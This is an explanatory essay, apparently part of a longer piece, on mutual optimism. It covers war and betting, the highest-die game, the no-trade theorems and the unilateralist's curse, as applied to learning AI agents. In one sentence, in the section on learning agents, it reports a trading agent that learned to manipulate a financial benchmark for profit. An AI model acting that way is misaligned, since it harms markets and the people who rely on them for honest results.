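# Mutual optimism: can learning agents with private information be led into harmful joint actions?

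## What mutual optimism is, and the game used to study it

Mutual optimism occurs when two agents, each judging only by its own information, both expect to gain from an action that cannot benefit both. For example, two governments may go to war because each expects to win. Two speculators may trade a share, and both pay broker fees, because each is sure the other has the price wrong. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars, and economists have a closely related literature on trade. More recently, researchers who study artificial agents have taken up the wider problem of how agents interact when they have different information.

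It is puzzling that two agents would both choose to fight, because fighting leaves them worse off in total. A war destroys lives and property, and a bet with a fee leaves the bettors with less money between them than they brought. The loser would have done better to stay out, and even the winner would have preferred to get the same prize without fighting for it.

### Blainey's answer and Fearon's question

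The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey gave the best-known answer in *The Causes of War* (1973), a study of about three centuries of conflict. He wrote that wars usually begin "when two nations disagree on their relative strength" (quoted in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*, 1995). In his account, most nations entered their wars more optimistic than the facts justified. *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the book's fourth edition (2025), quotes a blunter version of the claim, that "Each of the opposing leaders expected victory", though they could not all win.

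James Fearon, a political scientist, thought that this left the main question open. Suppose that two people can divide $100 however they agree to. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and the winner takes the whole $100. If each is equally likely to win, the fight is worth an average of 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In these splits, each person's share is between $30 and $70, a range equal to the $40 that fighting would cost them in total. Fearon therefore asked what stops two parties who both know that a fight is costly from agreeing on such a split.

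Conflicting estimates can leave no split that both sides would accept. If each side is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives $80 to both. Even without certainty, no acceptable split exists at these costs once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.4. The true chances of victory must add up to 1, but separate estimates of them can add up to as much as 2, and the lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* treat this case. Fey and Ramsay (2007) point out in *Mutual Optimism and War* that only one side has to think it is the favourite. A side that gives itself a 98 percent chance will hold out for $78, a side that gives itself 45 percent will hold out for $25, and together they want $103.

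Fearon finds something like this before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Unlike the Russians, he knew that Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and he knew how far a decade of reform and training had improved the Japanese army.

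Blainey attributed such disagreements to human irrationality, to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". Fearon separates that explanation from two others. Analysts may differ because war is complicated and some handle the complexity better than others, or because each side has information that the other lacks. Under his strict definition of rationality, only the difference in information can explain why rational agents disagree, since two rational agents with the same evidence should arrive at the same probabilities. Mathematics can answer the narrower question of whether a difference in information alone can lead two rational agents into a fight that both know to be wasteful.

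### The highest-die game

Fey and Ramsay introduce the question with a simple game. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die and see only their own number. They then simultaneously announce whether to join a contest. If both join, they compare dice. The player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, neither wins anything from the other in a tie, and each pays a cost c whatever the result. If either declines, both get 0. Fey and Ramsay allow any c between 0 and 1/6. A cost of 0.05 makes the arithmetic easy.

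The requirement that both join is called the *mutual-consent rule*. Blainey held much the same view of war, writing that it needs "the consent of at least two nations" (quoted in a review from the Hoover Institution). Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that the rule lets one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. This objection applies to wars but much less to bets and trades, which nobody can ordinarily force on an unwilling partner.

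In game theory, *private information* is evidence that one agent has and the others lack, such as the number Alice sees on her own die. An agent's *type* is what it privately knows when it chooses. Alice has six possible types, one for each number she can roll, so after rolling a 4 she is type 4. The *common prior* is the probability distribution that all agents would share before receiving private information. In this game it gives each of the 36 possible pairs of numbers a probability of 1/36.

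In game theory, a fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Alice and Bob read the rules in separate rooms, both know them, but Alice cannot be sure that Bob does, so the rules are not common knowledge. They become common knowledge if an umpire reads them aloud while both sit at the table.

The contest has a *common value*, which means that each agent's payoff from it depends on both agents' private information. With a 5, Alice wins 1 if Bob sees a 4 and loses 1 if he sees a 6. By contrast, when someone buys a poster because she likes the picture, the seller's private opinion of it doesn't affect how much she enjoys it.

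A strategy specifies an action for every type, for example "join on a 6, otherwise decline". A *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. In one such equilibrium, both players always decline. If Bob never joins, no contest takes place whatever Alice announces, so she cannot gain by switching. The same reasoning applies to Bob.

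*Joint loss* is the amount by which the agents' summed payoffs fall short of the best available alternative. In every contest, the winner gains the 1 that the loser loses, so the payoffs sum to the two players' costs, a total of −0.1. If either player had declined, the total would have been 0, so the joint loss is 0.1.

### What a naive player does

A player might look at her own die and assume that the other is equally likely to show any number from 1 to 6. If her die shows k, she beats the k − 1 lower numbers and loses to the 6 − k higher ones, so she expects to win ((k − 1) − (6 − k))/6 = (2k − 7)/6. After subtracting the cost c, the contest is worth (2k − 7)/6 − c to her.

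| Number seen | Numbers it beats | Numbers it loses to | Expected payoff at c = 0.05 | Naive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | −0.883 | decline |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | −0.550 | decline |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −0.217 | decline |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | +0.117 | join |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | +0.450 | join |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | +0.783 | join |

So she joins on 4, 5 or 6. (The limit on c comes from the fourth row. A player with a 4 expects to win only 1/6 before costs, and a cost of 1/6 or more would remove her reason to join.)

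Two naive players enter a contest when both dice show at least 4, which happens in 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of rounds. Suppose Alice has a 5 and Bob a 4. She expects to gain 0.45 and he expects to gain 0.117, a total of 0.567, but a contest always reduces their combined payoff by 0.1. Alice gains 0.95 and Bob loses 1.05. In three of the nine pairs that lead to a contest, the numbers are equal and both players lose only the fee.

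Over a hundred rounds, the pair will have about 25 contests and lose about 2.5 points between them. This loss is small only because the fee, c, is small. The players' error is more striking: averaged over the contests that take place, a naive player expects 0.45 and receives −0.05. That gap of half a point is the same for every permitted value of c, so a lower fee reduces the loss but not the error.

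Every row of the table is right for an opponent whose die could show any number. But the contest takes place only if Bob has agreed to play, and Fey and Ramsay prove that players who take this fully into account never have a contest.

### Harms that look similar

In the prisoner's dilemma, too, two agents make choices that leave both worse off. Each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept silent. Neither has misjudged anything, and each would still confess if they knew the other's evidence and decision. But if Alice and Bob could see each other's dice, they would not compete, because whoever had the lower number would decline, and in a tie both would.

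Mutual optimism also differs from failure to coordinate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "miscoordination" for agents that fail to cooperate although they have the same goal. For example, two friends who want to meet but cannot phone each other might go to different cafés. They fail because their choices don't match, and agreeing on a plan beforehand would have prevented it. Alice and Bob, by contrast, lose their 0.1 when their choices match because both choose "join".

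Overconfidence comes closest to mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar list psychological bias, nationalist fervour and bounded rationality alongside private information as possible sources of inflated hopes in war, and from the outside the results may look identical. But overconfidence is an error in reading one's own evidence. A player who rolls a 3 and rates it like a 5 is overconfident, and so is a language model that gives itself a 90 percent chance when its evidence supports 60. The naive player doesn't make this kind of error. If she played every 4 she rolled against an opponent who had to join, she would win half the time, tie one time in six and lose one time in three, as she predicted. Her estimate fails only when the opponent is free to refuse. A developer who tested each agent alone and corrected its estimates until they matched the results would therefore remove overconfidence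 but not mutual optimism.

### Learning agents and what they know

*Learning agent* covers several kinds of system. Some learn from reward by trying actions and shifting towards those that earned more. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading agent that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark in pursuit of profit. Others use a model trained on past data to estimate the chance of winning, and a fixed rule makes them join whenever the estimate is high enough. If the data came from random pairs of dice, such a system would reproduce the table above almost exactly. The term also includes language models that act from a prompt, although their training usually ended before the interaction began. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a page of course material from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the example of Claude, a language model that its developer, Anthropic, assigned to run a small shop in its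 office.

What "expects to gain" means depends on the system. For a reward-trained agent, it means that the learned value of joining exceeds the learned value of declining. When a predictor determines the choice, it means that the forecast exceeds the threshold. For a language model, one can use either its stated probability or its action, and the two may disagree. None of this requires the system to hold beliefs as a person does. Private information can be an observation that only one agent receives, an input that only one predictor has, or a passage that appears in only one model's prompt.

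Hammond and colleagues count *information asymmetries* among seven risk factors for groups of advanced AI agents. These are situations in which interacting agents "possess different levels of information bearing on a joint action". Some asymmetries arise because the agents lack the time or the channel to tell each other everything, which can happen even when they share a goal. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that incomplete information can make agents with almost fully aligned goals interact as though their interests partly conflicted.

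Hammond and colleagues expect incentives to become the more important obstacle as AI systems grow more capable. Selfish agents guard information because it is valuable. In their example of a used car, the seller knows the car's condition but the buyer cannot take the seller's word for it, so a sound car may go unsold. Similarly, an agent that bargains without knowing the other's limits has to weigh a better deal against the risk of refusal. They conclude that general advances in AI "may not solve such problems by default", because the failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of capability.

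The support for that conclusion is mostly theoretical. It comes from the economics of bargaining and the same work on war by Fearon and by Slantchev and Tarar, while the accompanying case study concerns market manipulation, not failed bargains. The conclusion also fits some harms better than others. The unsold car is a missed good trade, whereas Alice and Bob enter a bad contest. A more capable seller may just become better at hiding rust. In the highest-die game, however, the loss shrinks if even one player, holding a 4, thinks about which numbers would lead the other to say yes, and neither player has to disclose anything.

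## Why rational agents should refuse the bet

Suppose Alice has a 4 and Bob is a naive player, who joins on a 4, 5 or 6. Her choice matters only when he joins too, so she should value the contest assuming his die shows at least 4.

### Solving the highest-die game

The table gives Alice's payoff for each pair of numbers on which two naive players compete, with the cost c at 0.05.

| Alice's die | Bob has a 4 | Bob has a 5 | Bob has a 6 | Average |
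|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.05 | −1.05 | −1.05 | −0.717 |
| 5 | +0.95 | −0.05 | −1.05 | −0.05 |
| 6 | +0.95 | +0.95 | −0.05 | +0.617 |

For any cost c, Alice earns −2/3 − c on average with a 4, −c with a 5 and 2/3 − c with a 6. She cannot win with a 4, and with a 5 she wins as often as she loses, so she has no expected gain to cover the cost. She should therefore join only with a 6.

Alice valued a 4 at +0.117 when she considered only her own die. That value depended on beating a 1, 2 or 3, the only numbers a 4 can beat, but Bob stays out on exactly those numbers.

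Bob can make the same calculation. If Alice joins only on a 6, he loses 1.05 by joining on any lower number, and on a 6 he ties and pays 0.05. So he never joins, and no contest takes place.

Fey and Ramsay reach this conclusion by removing one number at a time. They remove the 4 first, because it can at best tie with an opponent who joins on 4 or more. Against an opponent who joins on a 5 or 6, a 5 ties half the time and loses half the time, so they remove it next, and then the 6. They could have removed the 5 together with the 4, since the 5 already loses 0.05 in the table, but the result is the same.

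Both routes start from a naive opponent, so they leave open whether a cleverer pair of strategies could sustain a contest. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* gives a short argument about traders that also rules this out for dice. In equilibrium, Alice does at least as well as she would by always declining, which gives her 0. Her average payoff over all possible rolls is therefore at least 0, and so is Bob's. But their payoffs from any contest add up to −0.1, so both averages can be at least 0 only if they never compete.

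This proof works for any fee c above zero. With no fee, two players with 6s could compete, tie and be no worse off.

The proof also assumes that each player already responds correctly to the other's strategy. A player who has to work out that strategy needs some idea of how the other reasons. Alice can refuse with a 4 or a 5 knowing only that Bob avoids bad odds, but to refuse with a 6 she has to believe that he has made the same calculation about her.

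### When opinions have to meet

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who start from the same prior and then receive different private information. He proved that if the probability each now gives to some event is common knowledge, the two probabilities must be equal.

One of his examples uses a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by thinking every bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they share these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

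It is not enough for them to know each other's probabilities. To adapt another of Aumann's examples, suppose a computer picks a number from 1 to 4 at random. Alice learns whether it is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is 4. They both want to know the probability that the number is 1 or 4.

If the number is 1, Alice knows that it is low and puts the probability at 1/2. Bob knows only that it is not 4 and puts the probability at 1/3. They disagree even though each can work out the other's probability. Bob knows that Alice arrives at 1/2 whether the number is low or high, and Alice knows that Bob must have ruled out 4 because the number is low.

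Bob doesn't know whether Alice knows his estimate. As far as he can tell, the number could be 3, in which case Alice would have to allow for a 4, and a 4 would have made Bob certain. Suppose Bob announces his estimate of 1/3. If the number were 3, Alice would infer that from his announcement, and her estimate would drop to 0. She replies that her estimate is still 1/2, so Bob rules out 3 and raises his own estimate to 1/2.

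Aumann's theorem requires both people to start from a common prior and update it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Each person's private information must sort the possible situations into groups that do not overlap, as Alice's information sorts the four numbers into low and high. Each must also know how the other's information works, and the resulting probabilities must be common knowledge. Aumann thought that requiring each person to know how the other's information works did not make the theorem less general, since a full description of any situation would include how each person learned about it.

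*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies further assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem leaves out. Two people must share a prior, and it must also be common knowledge between them which prior it is and that each of them updates on it.

Aumann's result doesn't apply directly to the dice game, because Alice and Bob never announce a probability. When Bob says "join", he reveals only that he expects to gain.

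### From opinions to trades

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a similar theorem for people who reveal no more than their willingness to trade. They introduce it with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and wonders whether to speculate on it. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- Before anyone receives private information, no trade could make one trader better off without making another worse off.
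- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- The traders agree on how to interpret evidence, meaning how likely each report would be if the crop were good and if it were bad. They may disagree about how likely a good crop is, so this is weaker than a common prior.
- Each trader's information sorts the possible situations into groups that do not overlap.
- When they trade, it is common knowledge that the goods exist to carry out the trade and that every trader likes it at least as much as not trading.

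Under these conditions, every trader is indifferent between trading and not trading. If they all dislike risk, they do not trade at all. Both results hold whatever form the market takes.

The assumption about the starting point removes every motive for trading except the hope of winning a bet. A farmer may sell a crop in advance to secure a certain income, which can benefit both the farmer and the buyer. Once the traders have made all such deals, anyone who wants another must be hoping to win a bet, and so must whoever accepts the other side. Their agreement to trade is then bad news for at least one of them. The economist Milton Harris called the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

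In the highest-die game, each player starts from 0, and a contest can only reduce their combined total. By the theorem, the players would be indifferent to a contest at best, and because a contest carries a fee, they would prefer to refuse it.

Alice could reject a 4 or 5 by thinking one step ahead about Bob. Milgrom and Stokey give an example in which one step of such reasoning changes nothing. Two traders consider a one-dollar bet whose odds depend on a signal from 1 to 5, which neither trader learns exactly.

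| Signal | Probability of the signal | Trader 1's chance of winning | Trader 1 learns | Trader 2 learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | "1 or 2" | "1" |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | "1 or 2" | "2 or 3" |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | "3 or 4" | "2 or 3" |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.75 | "3 or 4" | "4 or 5" |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | "5" | "4 or 5" |

Suppose the signal is 3, so the odds are in fact even. Trader 1 knows that it is 3 or 4 and calculates a 2/3 chance of winning. Trader 2 knows that it is 2 or 3 and also calculates a 2/3 chance of winning, so if both traders are naive, they bet.

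Trader 1 can now consider what Trader 2's acceptance reveals. If the signal is 3, Trader 2 will accept. If it is 4, Trader 2 will see "4 or 5", calculate a 5/9 chance of winning and also accept. Trader 1 therefore learns nothing new from the acceptance. Trader 2 reasons the same way, and they still bet.

To see what is wrong, the traders have to start from the ends of the table. Trader 2 refuses at signal 1, where Trader 1 has an 80 percent chance of winning. So if Trader 1 sees "1 or 2" and Trader 2 accepts, the signal must be 2, where Trader 1 has only a 25 percent chance and should refuse. At the other end, Trader 1 refuses at signal 5. So if Trader 2 sees "4 or 5" and Trader 1 accepts, the signal must be 4, where Trader 2 has only a 25 percent chance and should refuse. Both could then accept only at signal 3, where the bet has an expected value of zero for each of them, and the smallest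 fee or dislike of risk makes both refuse.

So an agent can still accept a bet it should refuse if it considers only what the other's acceptance reveals and assumes that the other is naive. If the bet carried a fee, both of these traders would pay it, because each would think the even bet favourable.

### How talking about a bet undoes it

Milgrom and Stokey assume that everyone's willingness to trade is common knowledge when they trade. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, model how two people could reach that common knowledge by discussing a bet. If they share a prior and each knows what the other would learn in each possible situation, discussing whether the bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable. Sonsino (1998), in *Geanakoplos and Sebenius model with noise*, restates the theorem for two people who care only about their average winnings and consider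 a bet in which one gains what the other loses. They may reconsider the bet repeatedly before any money changes hands, and one of them must reject it within a finite number of rounds.

Suppose an umpire repeatedly asks Alice and Bob whether they still want to play the dice game. Each says yes if playing looks profitable given what he or she knows so far, and both hear the answers. The dice game needs at most three rounds of questions.

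If Alice has a 5 and Bob a 4, both say yes in the first round. Each then knows that the other has at least a 4, so Alice values the contest at −0.05 and Bob at −0.717, and both withdraw in the second round. If both have 6s, they say yes twice, because a 6 is still worth +0.617 against an opponent who has at least a 4. After the second yes, each knows that the other also has a 6. The contest is then a certain tie, worth −0.05 to each, so both withdraw in the third round.

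The same thing happens in larger problems. Each yes either rules out some possibility or reveals nothing new. With finitely many possibilities, the players must eventually reach a round in which neither learns anything. If both still said yes at that point, it would be common knowledge that both expected to gain. The bet would then have to be profitable for both on average over the same set of situations, which is impossible when one player's gain is the other's loss.

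### The proof for war

A player who declines in the dice game gets exactly 0, but a government that decides not to fight gets a settlement, and it may have private information about how good that settlement will be. Fey and Ramsay extended the no-trade results to this case, in which the payoffs from war and from peace are both uncertain.

A *state* is a complete description of one possible situation, including the quality of the troops, the reliability of allies and anything else that matters. In each state, side 1 has a chance p₁ of winning a prize worth 1, and side 2 has a chance p₂, with p₁ + p₂ = 1. A settlement would give them shares r₁ and r₂ of the prize, which also add up to 1. Fighting costs them c₁ and c₂, both above zero. War takes place only if both sides stand firm.

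Side 1's gain from fighting instead of settling is then g₁ = p₁ − r₁ − c₁, and side 2's gain is g₂ = p₂ − r₂ − c₂. Their sum is g₁ + g₂ = 1 − 1 − (c₁ + c₂), which is negative in every state. In Fearon's dispute over $100, where fighting cost each side $20, the gains always sum to −$40.

Each side knows only which of its *information cells* contains the true state. A cell is a group of states that the side cannot tell apart. When Alice rolls a 4, her cell contains six states, one for each number Bob might have. Information is *partitional* if a side's cells never overlap and together cover every state. An event is *public* if both sides know about it whenever it happens.

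Fey and Ramsay's Theorem 1 is that if two sides have a common prior and partitional information, and war is a public event, then war does not occur in any Bayes-Nash equilibrium. To prove this, suppose there is an equilibrium in which war occurs, and let W be the set of states in which the two sides fight.

1. In every state in W, each side's expected gain from fighting, judged from its own cell, must be at least zero. If it were negative, that side would settle. This step assumes that either side can choose the settlement whenever the other stands firm. It also assumes that the terms do not depend on anyone's conduct in the crisis, because otherwise a side that switched might get worse terms than r₁ or r₂.

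2. War is public, so both sides know when the state is in W. If W contains one state from a cell, it must contain the whole cell. Otherwise a side in that cell could not tell whether there was a war. W is therefore made up of whole cells of side 1, and equally of whole cells of side 2.

3. Side 1's expected gain over the whole of W is a weighted average of its expected gains in the cells that make up W. None of these is negative, so the average cannot be negative. The same holds for side 2. This step requires partitional information, because overlapping cells would count some states more than once.

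4. Both sides have averaged over the same states. Because they have a common prior, they have also given those states the same probabilities. Their two averages therefore add up to the average of g₁ + g₂ over W, which must then be at least zero. But fighting costs something, so g₁ + g₂ is negative in every state. This is a contradiction, so there is no such equilibrium.

Aumann's own proof works by the same averaging over cells, with the probability of an event in place of the gain from fighting.

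The payoff table for the dice game illustrates the contradiction. Suppose an umpire reads out both naive players' announcements before anyone compares the dice, so both know a contest is coming. W is then the nine pairs in the table. Alice's cells are the rows, and her average payoffs in them, −0.717, −0.05 and +0.617, have a mean of −0.05. Bob's cells are the columns, with the same three averages and the same mean. If every type that had joined were willing to continue, neither mean could be negative. So some types must want to withdraw, and these are the 4s and 5s, whose averages are negative.

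In the game itself, the players choose before they hear each other's announcements. This doesn't matter to a player who thinks ahead, because her choice to join has an effect only if the other player joins too.

### What the assumptions leave out

Assuming that a rational agent's cells do not overlap rules out a common kind of mistake. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, gives the example of scientists who would detect gamma rays if the ozone layer were decaying. When the rays appear, the scientists know that the layer is decaying. When there are no rays, they should conclude that the layer is sound, but they may never have thought to look for any, and so they remain in doubt. Their cell when the layer is sound contains both possibilities, so it overlaps with their cell when the layer is decaying. Fey and Ramsay extend their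 theorem to some agents who make such mistakes.

The theorem shows that two rational sides cannot both remain optimistic when it is common knowledge that they are about to fight, but it does not rule out mutual optimism otherwise.

The conditions on the settlement may look harder to defend, and Slantchev and Tarar doubt that a government can secure peace merely by declining to fight. Fey and Ramsay do not claim that every crisis meets these conditions. They impose them so that wars with other causes are not mistaken for wars caused by mutual optimism, and their example of what could happen otherwise can be adapted to the $100 dispute. Suppose that each side is equally likely to win and that there are no secrets. If both negotiate, they get $50 each. If only one stands firm, it gets the whole $100 and the other gets nothing. If both stand firm, they fight, and each can expect $30. Standing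 firm pays better whatever the other side does ($100 instead of $50, or $30 instead of nothing), so they fight. Neither has misjudged its chances. They fight because the settlement gives everything to one side if only that side stands firm.

Fey and Ramsay suggest that historians should look again at the First World War with this in mind. Accounts of its outbreak often stress how confident both sides were. But Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, expected a conflict with Russia within a year or two and argued for fighting while Germany could still come out of a war fairly well. His argument rested on fear of a shift in power, which could lead to war even between two governments that agreed on who would win.

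## When rational agents still reach the harmful outcome

The proof against war assumes that either side can stop a fight by refusing it, as the mutual-consent rule allows. Under an *either-side rule*, the contest takes place if at least one player chooses it. With the same dice, 0.05 fee and perfect reasoning as before, Alice and Bob then compete in 35 of every 36 rounds.

### One player is enough

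If Bob chooses the contest, it happens whatever Alice does. Her choice matters only when he holds back, so she should assume he has when judging how good her roll is. Suppose he begins as a naive player, who chooses the contest on a 4, 5 or 6 and otherwise holds back.

| Alice's die | Bob has a 1 | Bob has a 2 | Bob has a 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −1.05 | −1.05 | −0.717 |
| 2 | +0.95 | −0.05 | −1.05 | −0.05 |
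| 3 | +0.95 | +0.95 | −0.05 | +0.617 |

Alice should now choose the contest with a 3, although a naive player values a 3 at −0.217. She can infer from Bob's reluctance that his number is low, which favors her, whereas under the mutual-consent rule she inferred from his willingness that it was high.

Bob can reason the same way and start choosing the contest on a 3. He then holds back only on a 1 or a 2. Against those numbers, Alice's 2 wins half the time and ties half the time, so choosing the contest on a 2 is worth 0.45 to her. Once both players choose the contest on a 2, they hold back only on a 1. The process stops there because a player with a 1 can at best tie and would still pay the fee.

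In the resulting equilibrium, each player chooses the contest on a roll of 2 or more, so they avoid it only when both roll a 1. Together they lose about 9.7 points over a hundred rounds. Two naive players under the same rule would compete in three quarters of rounds and lose 7.5 points, so thinking about the other player now increases the loss.

In the only other equilibrium without randomising, both players choose the contest on every number. Neither gains by changing, because neither can prevent the contest alone. There is no peaceful equilibrium, because if Bob never chose the contest, Alice would choose it with a 6 and expect to gain 0.783.

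Most of these contests involve no mutual optimism. In 9 of the 35 pairs of numbers that lead to a contest, both players have at least a 4, so both would expect to gain if they judged by their own dice alone. In 18 pairs only one player would expect to gain, and in the other 8 neither would.

### War between pessimists

Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, prove that this holds generally under the either-side rule. They call a side optimistic if, judging only by its own information, it prefers war to the peaceful settlement. Whenever war occurs in an equilibrium where neither side randomises, it also occurs in some situation where at least one side is not optimistic.

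In their most striking example, neither country is optimistic about war. Each of the two countries is equally likely to be type A, B or C. Types A and B are evenly matched, but type C has a weakness that gives either of them a 65 percent chance of beating it. A settlement is worth 0.5 to each country, victory is worth 1, and war reduces each country's payoff by 0.1.

A country of type A wins half its wars against A and B and 65 percent of its wars against C, an average of 55 percent. War is therefore worth 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 to it, which is less than the settlement. War is worth the same to a B and even less to a C. But suppose each country expects the other to attack unless it is a C. Then an A's decision matters only against a C, and war against a C is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55. So A and B both attack. The countries stay at peace only if both are type C, so the chance of war is 8 in 9.

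This example also has a peaceful equilibrium. If each country expects the other never to attack, its own decision matters against all three types, and war is worth only 0.45. The same two countries could therefore live in peace or almost always fight, depending on what each expects of the other. Fey and Ramsay prove that such a peaceful equilibrium exists only if no type of either country is optimistic. The dice game has no such equilibrium because its 4s, 5s and 6s are optimistic.

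Optimism on both sides can also end in peace. In another of their examples, type A has a new weapon such as poison gas, B has a defence against it, and C has neither. Type A beats C 90 percent of the time but beats B only 30 percent of the time, and every other pairing is even. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. A country of type B wins 70 percent of its wars against A and half of the rest, so its expected payoff from war is 0.517 and it is optimistic. In equilibrium, every country of type A attacks, so the decision of a type B country matters only when it faces another B or a C. War against either is worth 0.45, so it chooses to settle. When two countries of type B meet, neither attacks, even though both are optimistic.

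If one of those two Bs has complete information about the other country, it will never attack a B, since it knows that its chances against a B are at best even. The uninformed B can therefore no longer count on the other country to start the wars that the uninformed B would most like to fight. Its own decision matters against all three types again, so war is again worth 0.517 to it, and it attacks. Fey and Ramsay find more generally that if both sides are optimistic and one of them then learns the whole truth, war follows even where the two would otherwise have settled.

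Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, illustrate the difficulty of identifying a cause of war with the example of offices that students share in pairs. Either student can switch on the light, so finding two students in a lit office does not show that both were needed to turn it on. Similarly, a historian who finds that both governments expected to win has not shown that war required both to be confident.

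Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, recalls that when Russia ordered general mobilisation in 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. If war had required both sides' consent, each could have taken the other's enthusiasm as a warning and withdrawn. When one side can start a war alone, a warning that arrives with the attack is too late to prevent the war.

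### The unilateralist's curse

The either-side rule can harm people who want the same thing, as well as opponents in a contest like Alice and Bob. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

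The danger grows with the size of the group. Suppose a project is harmful and each member has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly judging it worthwhile. If their mistakes are independent and any member can go ahead alone, the chance that someone in a group of n does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Members who can act alone | Chance that somebody acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
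| 20 | 64.2% |
| 50 | 92.3% |

If every member had to agree, a group of five with the same individual error rate would approve a harmful project about three times in ten million. These figures hold only if members make mistakes independently. Fifty copies of one computer program with the same evidence would tend to make the same mistake, so the chance of a mistake would stay near 5 percent under either rule.

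Rational members can correct for the curse. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and everyone gains 1 if a good project goes ahead and loses 1 if a bad one does. Each of five members privately receives a report that is right 80 percent of the time. If each acts on a favourable report, a bad project goes ahead unless all five reports are unfavourable, so it goes ahead 67 percent of the time.

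A member with a favourable report should notice that her decision matters only if the other four hold back. If they act on favourable reports, then all four must have received unfavourable ones when they hold back. Her own report makes the project four times as likely to be good as bad, but each of theirs divides those odds by four. The odds that the project is good are then 4 ÷ 4⁴, or 1 to 64, so she should hold back too.

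A member should still sometimes act. If the other four would stay silent whatever their reports, she learns nothing from their silence and should act on an 80 percent chance that the project is good. In one stable arrangement, a single member follows her own report and the others leave the decision to her. A bad project then goes ahead 20 percent of the time instead of 67 percent.

Fey and Ramsay compare this reasoning to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. In both the laboratory and the dice game, an agent should consider what the others' silence implies. Bob's silence means he has a low number, which encourages Alice to compete, but the scientists' silence means they have bad news about something they all care about, which should discourage their colleague. Under the either-side rule, rational opponents can therefore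 still reach the harmful outcome, while rational colleagues can largely avoid it.

### Gambling on a better settlement

In most disputes, two sides that don't fight have to negotiate what each will get, which gives rational agents another reason to risk a fight. Slantchev and Tarar show how in a simple bargaining model.

Two governments dispute a prize worth 1. The proposer makes a single offer, and the responder either accepts it or goes to war. Only the responder knows whether it is strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 percent chance. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

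A strong responder expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from war, so it rejects any offer below 0.7. A weak responder accepts any offer of at least 0.3. The proposer therefore has two offers worth considering, 0.3 and 0.7.

| Offer to the responder | Proposer's payoff if the responder is weak | Proposer's payoff if the responder is strong | Average if each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 (peace) | 0.3 (peace) | 0.30 |
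| 0.3 | 0.7 (peace) | 0.1 (war) | 0.40 |

With even chances, the low offer has the higher expected payoff, although it leads to war half the time. Each war wastes 0.2, so the average joint loss is 0.1 per dispute.

The low offer gains the proposer 0.4 against a weak responder and costs it 0.2 against a strong one. If q is the probability that the responder is strong, the low offer is better whenever 0.4(1 − q) is greater than 0.2q, which is true when q is below 2/3. In general, this threshold is

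k = (pₛ − p_w) / (pₛ − p_w + c₁ + c₂),

where pₛ and p_w are the strong and weak responders' chances of winning and c₁ and c₂ are the two sides' costs. Here it is 0.4/0.6. A bigger difference between strong and weak raises the threshold, because the proposer can save more by making the low offer. Higher costs of war lower it.

Slantchev and Tarar call this the risk-return trade-off and regard it as one way mutual optimism causes war. They call the proposer optimistic when q is below k and the responder optimistic when it is strong. By those definitions, war occurs exactly when both are optimistic.

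But the proposer's optimism is accurate, unlike the naive dice player's. The proposer expects an average of 0.40 from the low offer and receives that over many disputes, while the naive dice player expects to gain 0.45 from each contest and instead loses 0.05. Better reasoning would not correct the proposer's choice, because the proposer has made no mistake. It knowingly accepts a risk of war because the better terms are worth more to it.

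#### Why a last-minute phone call does not help

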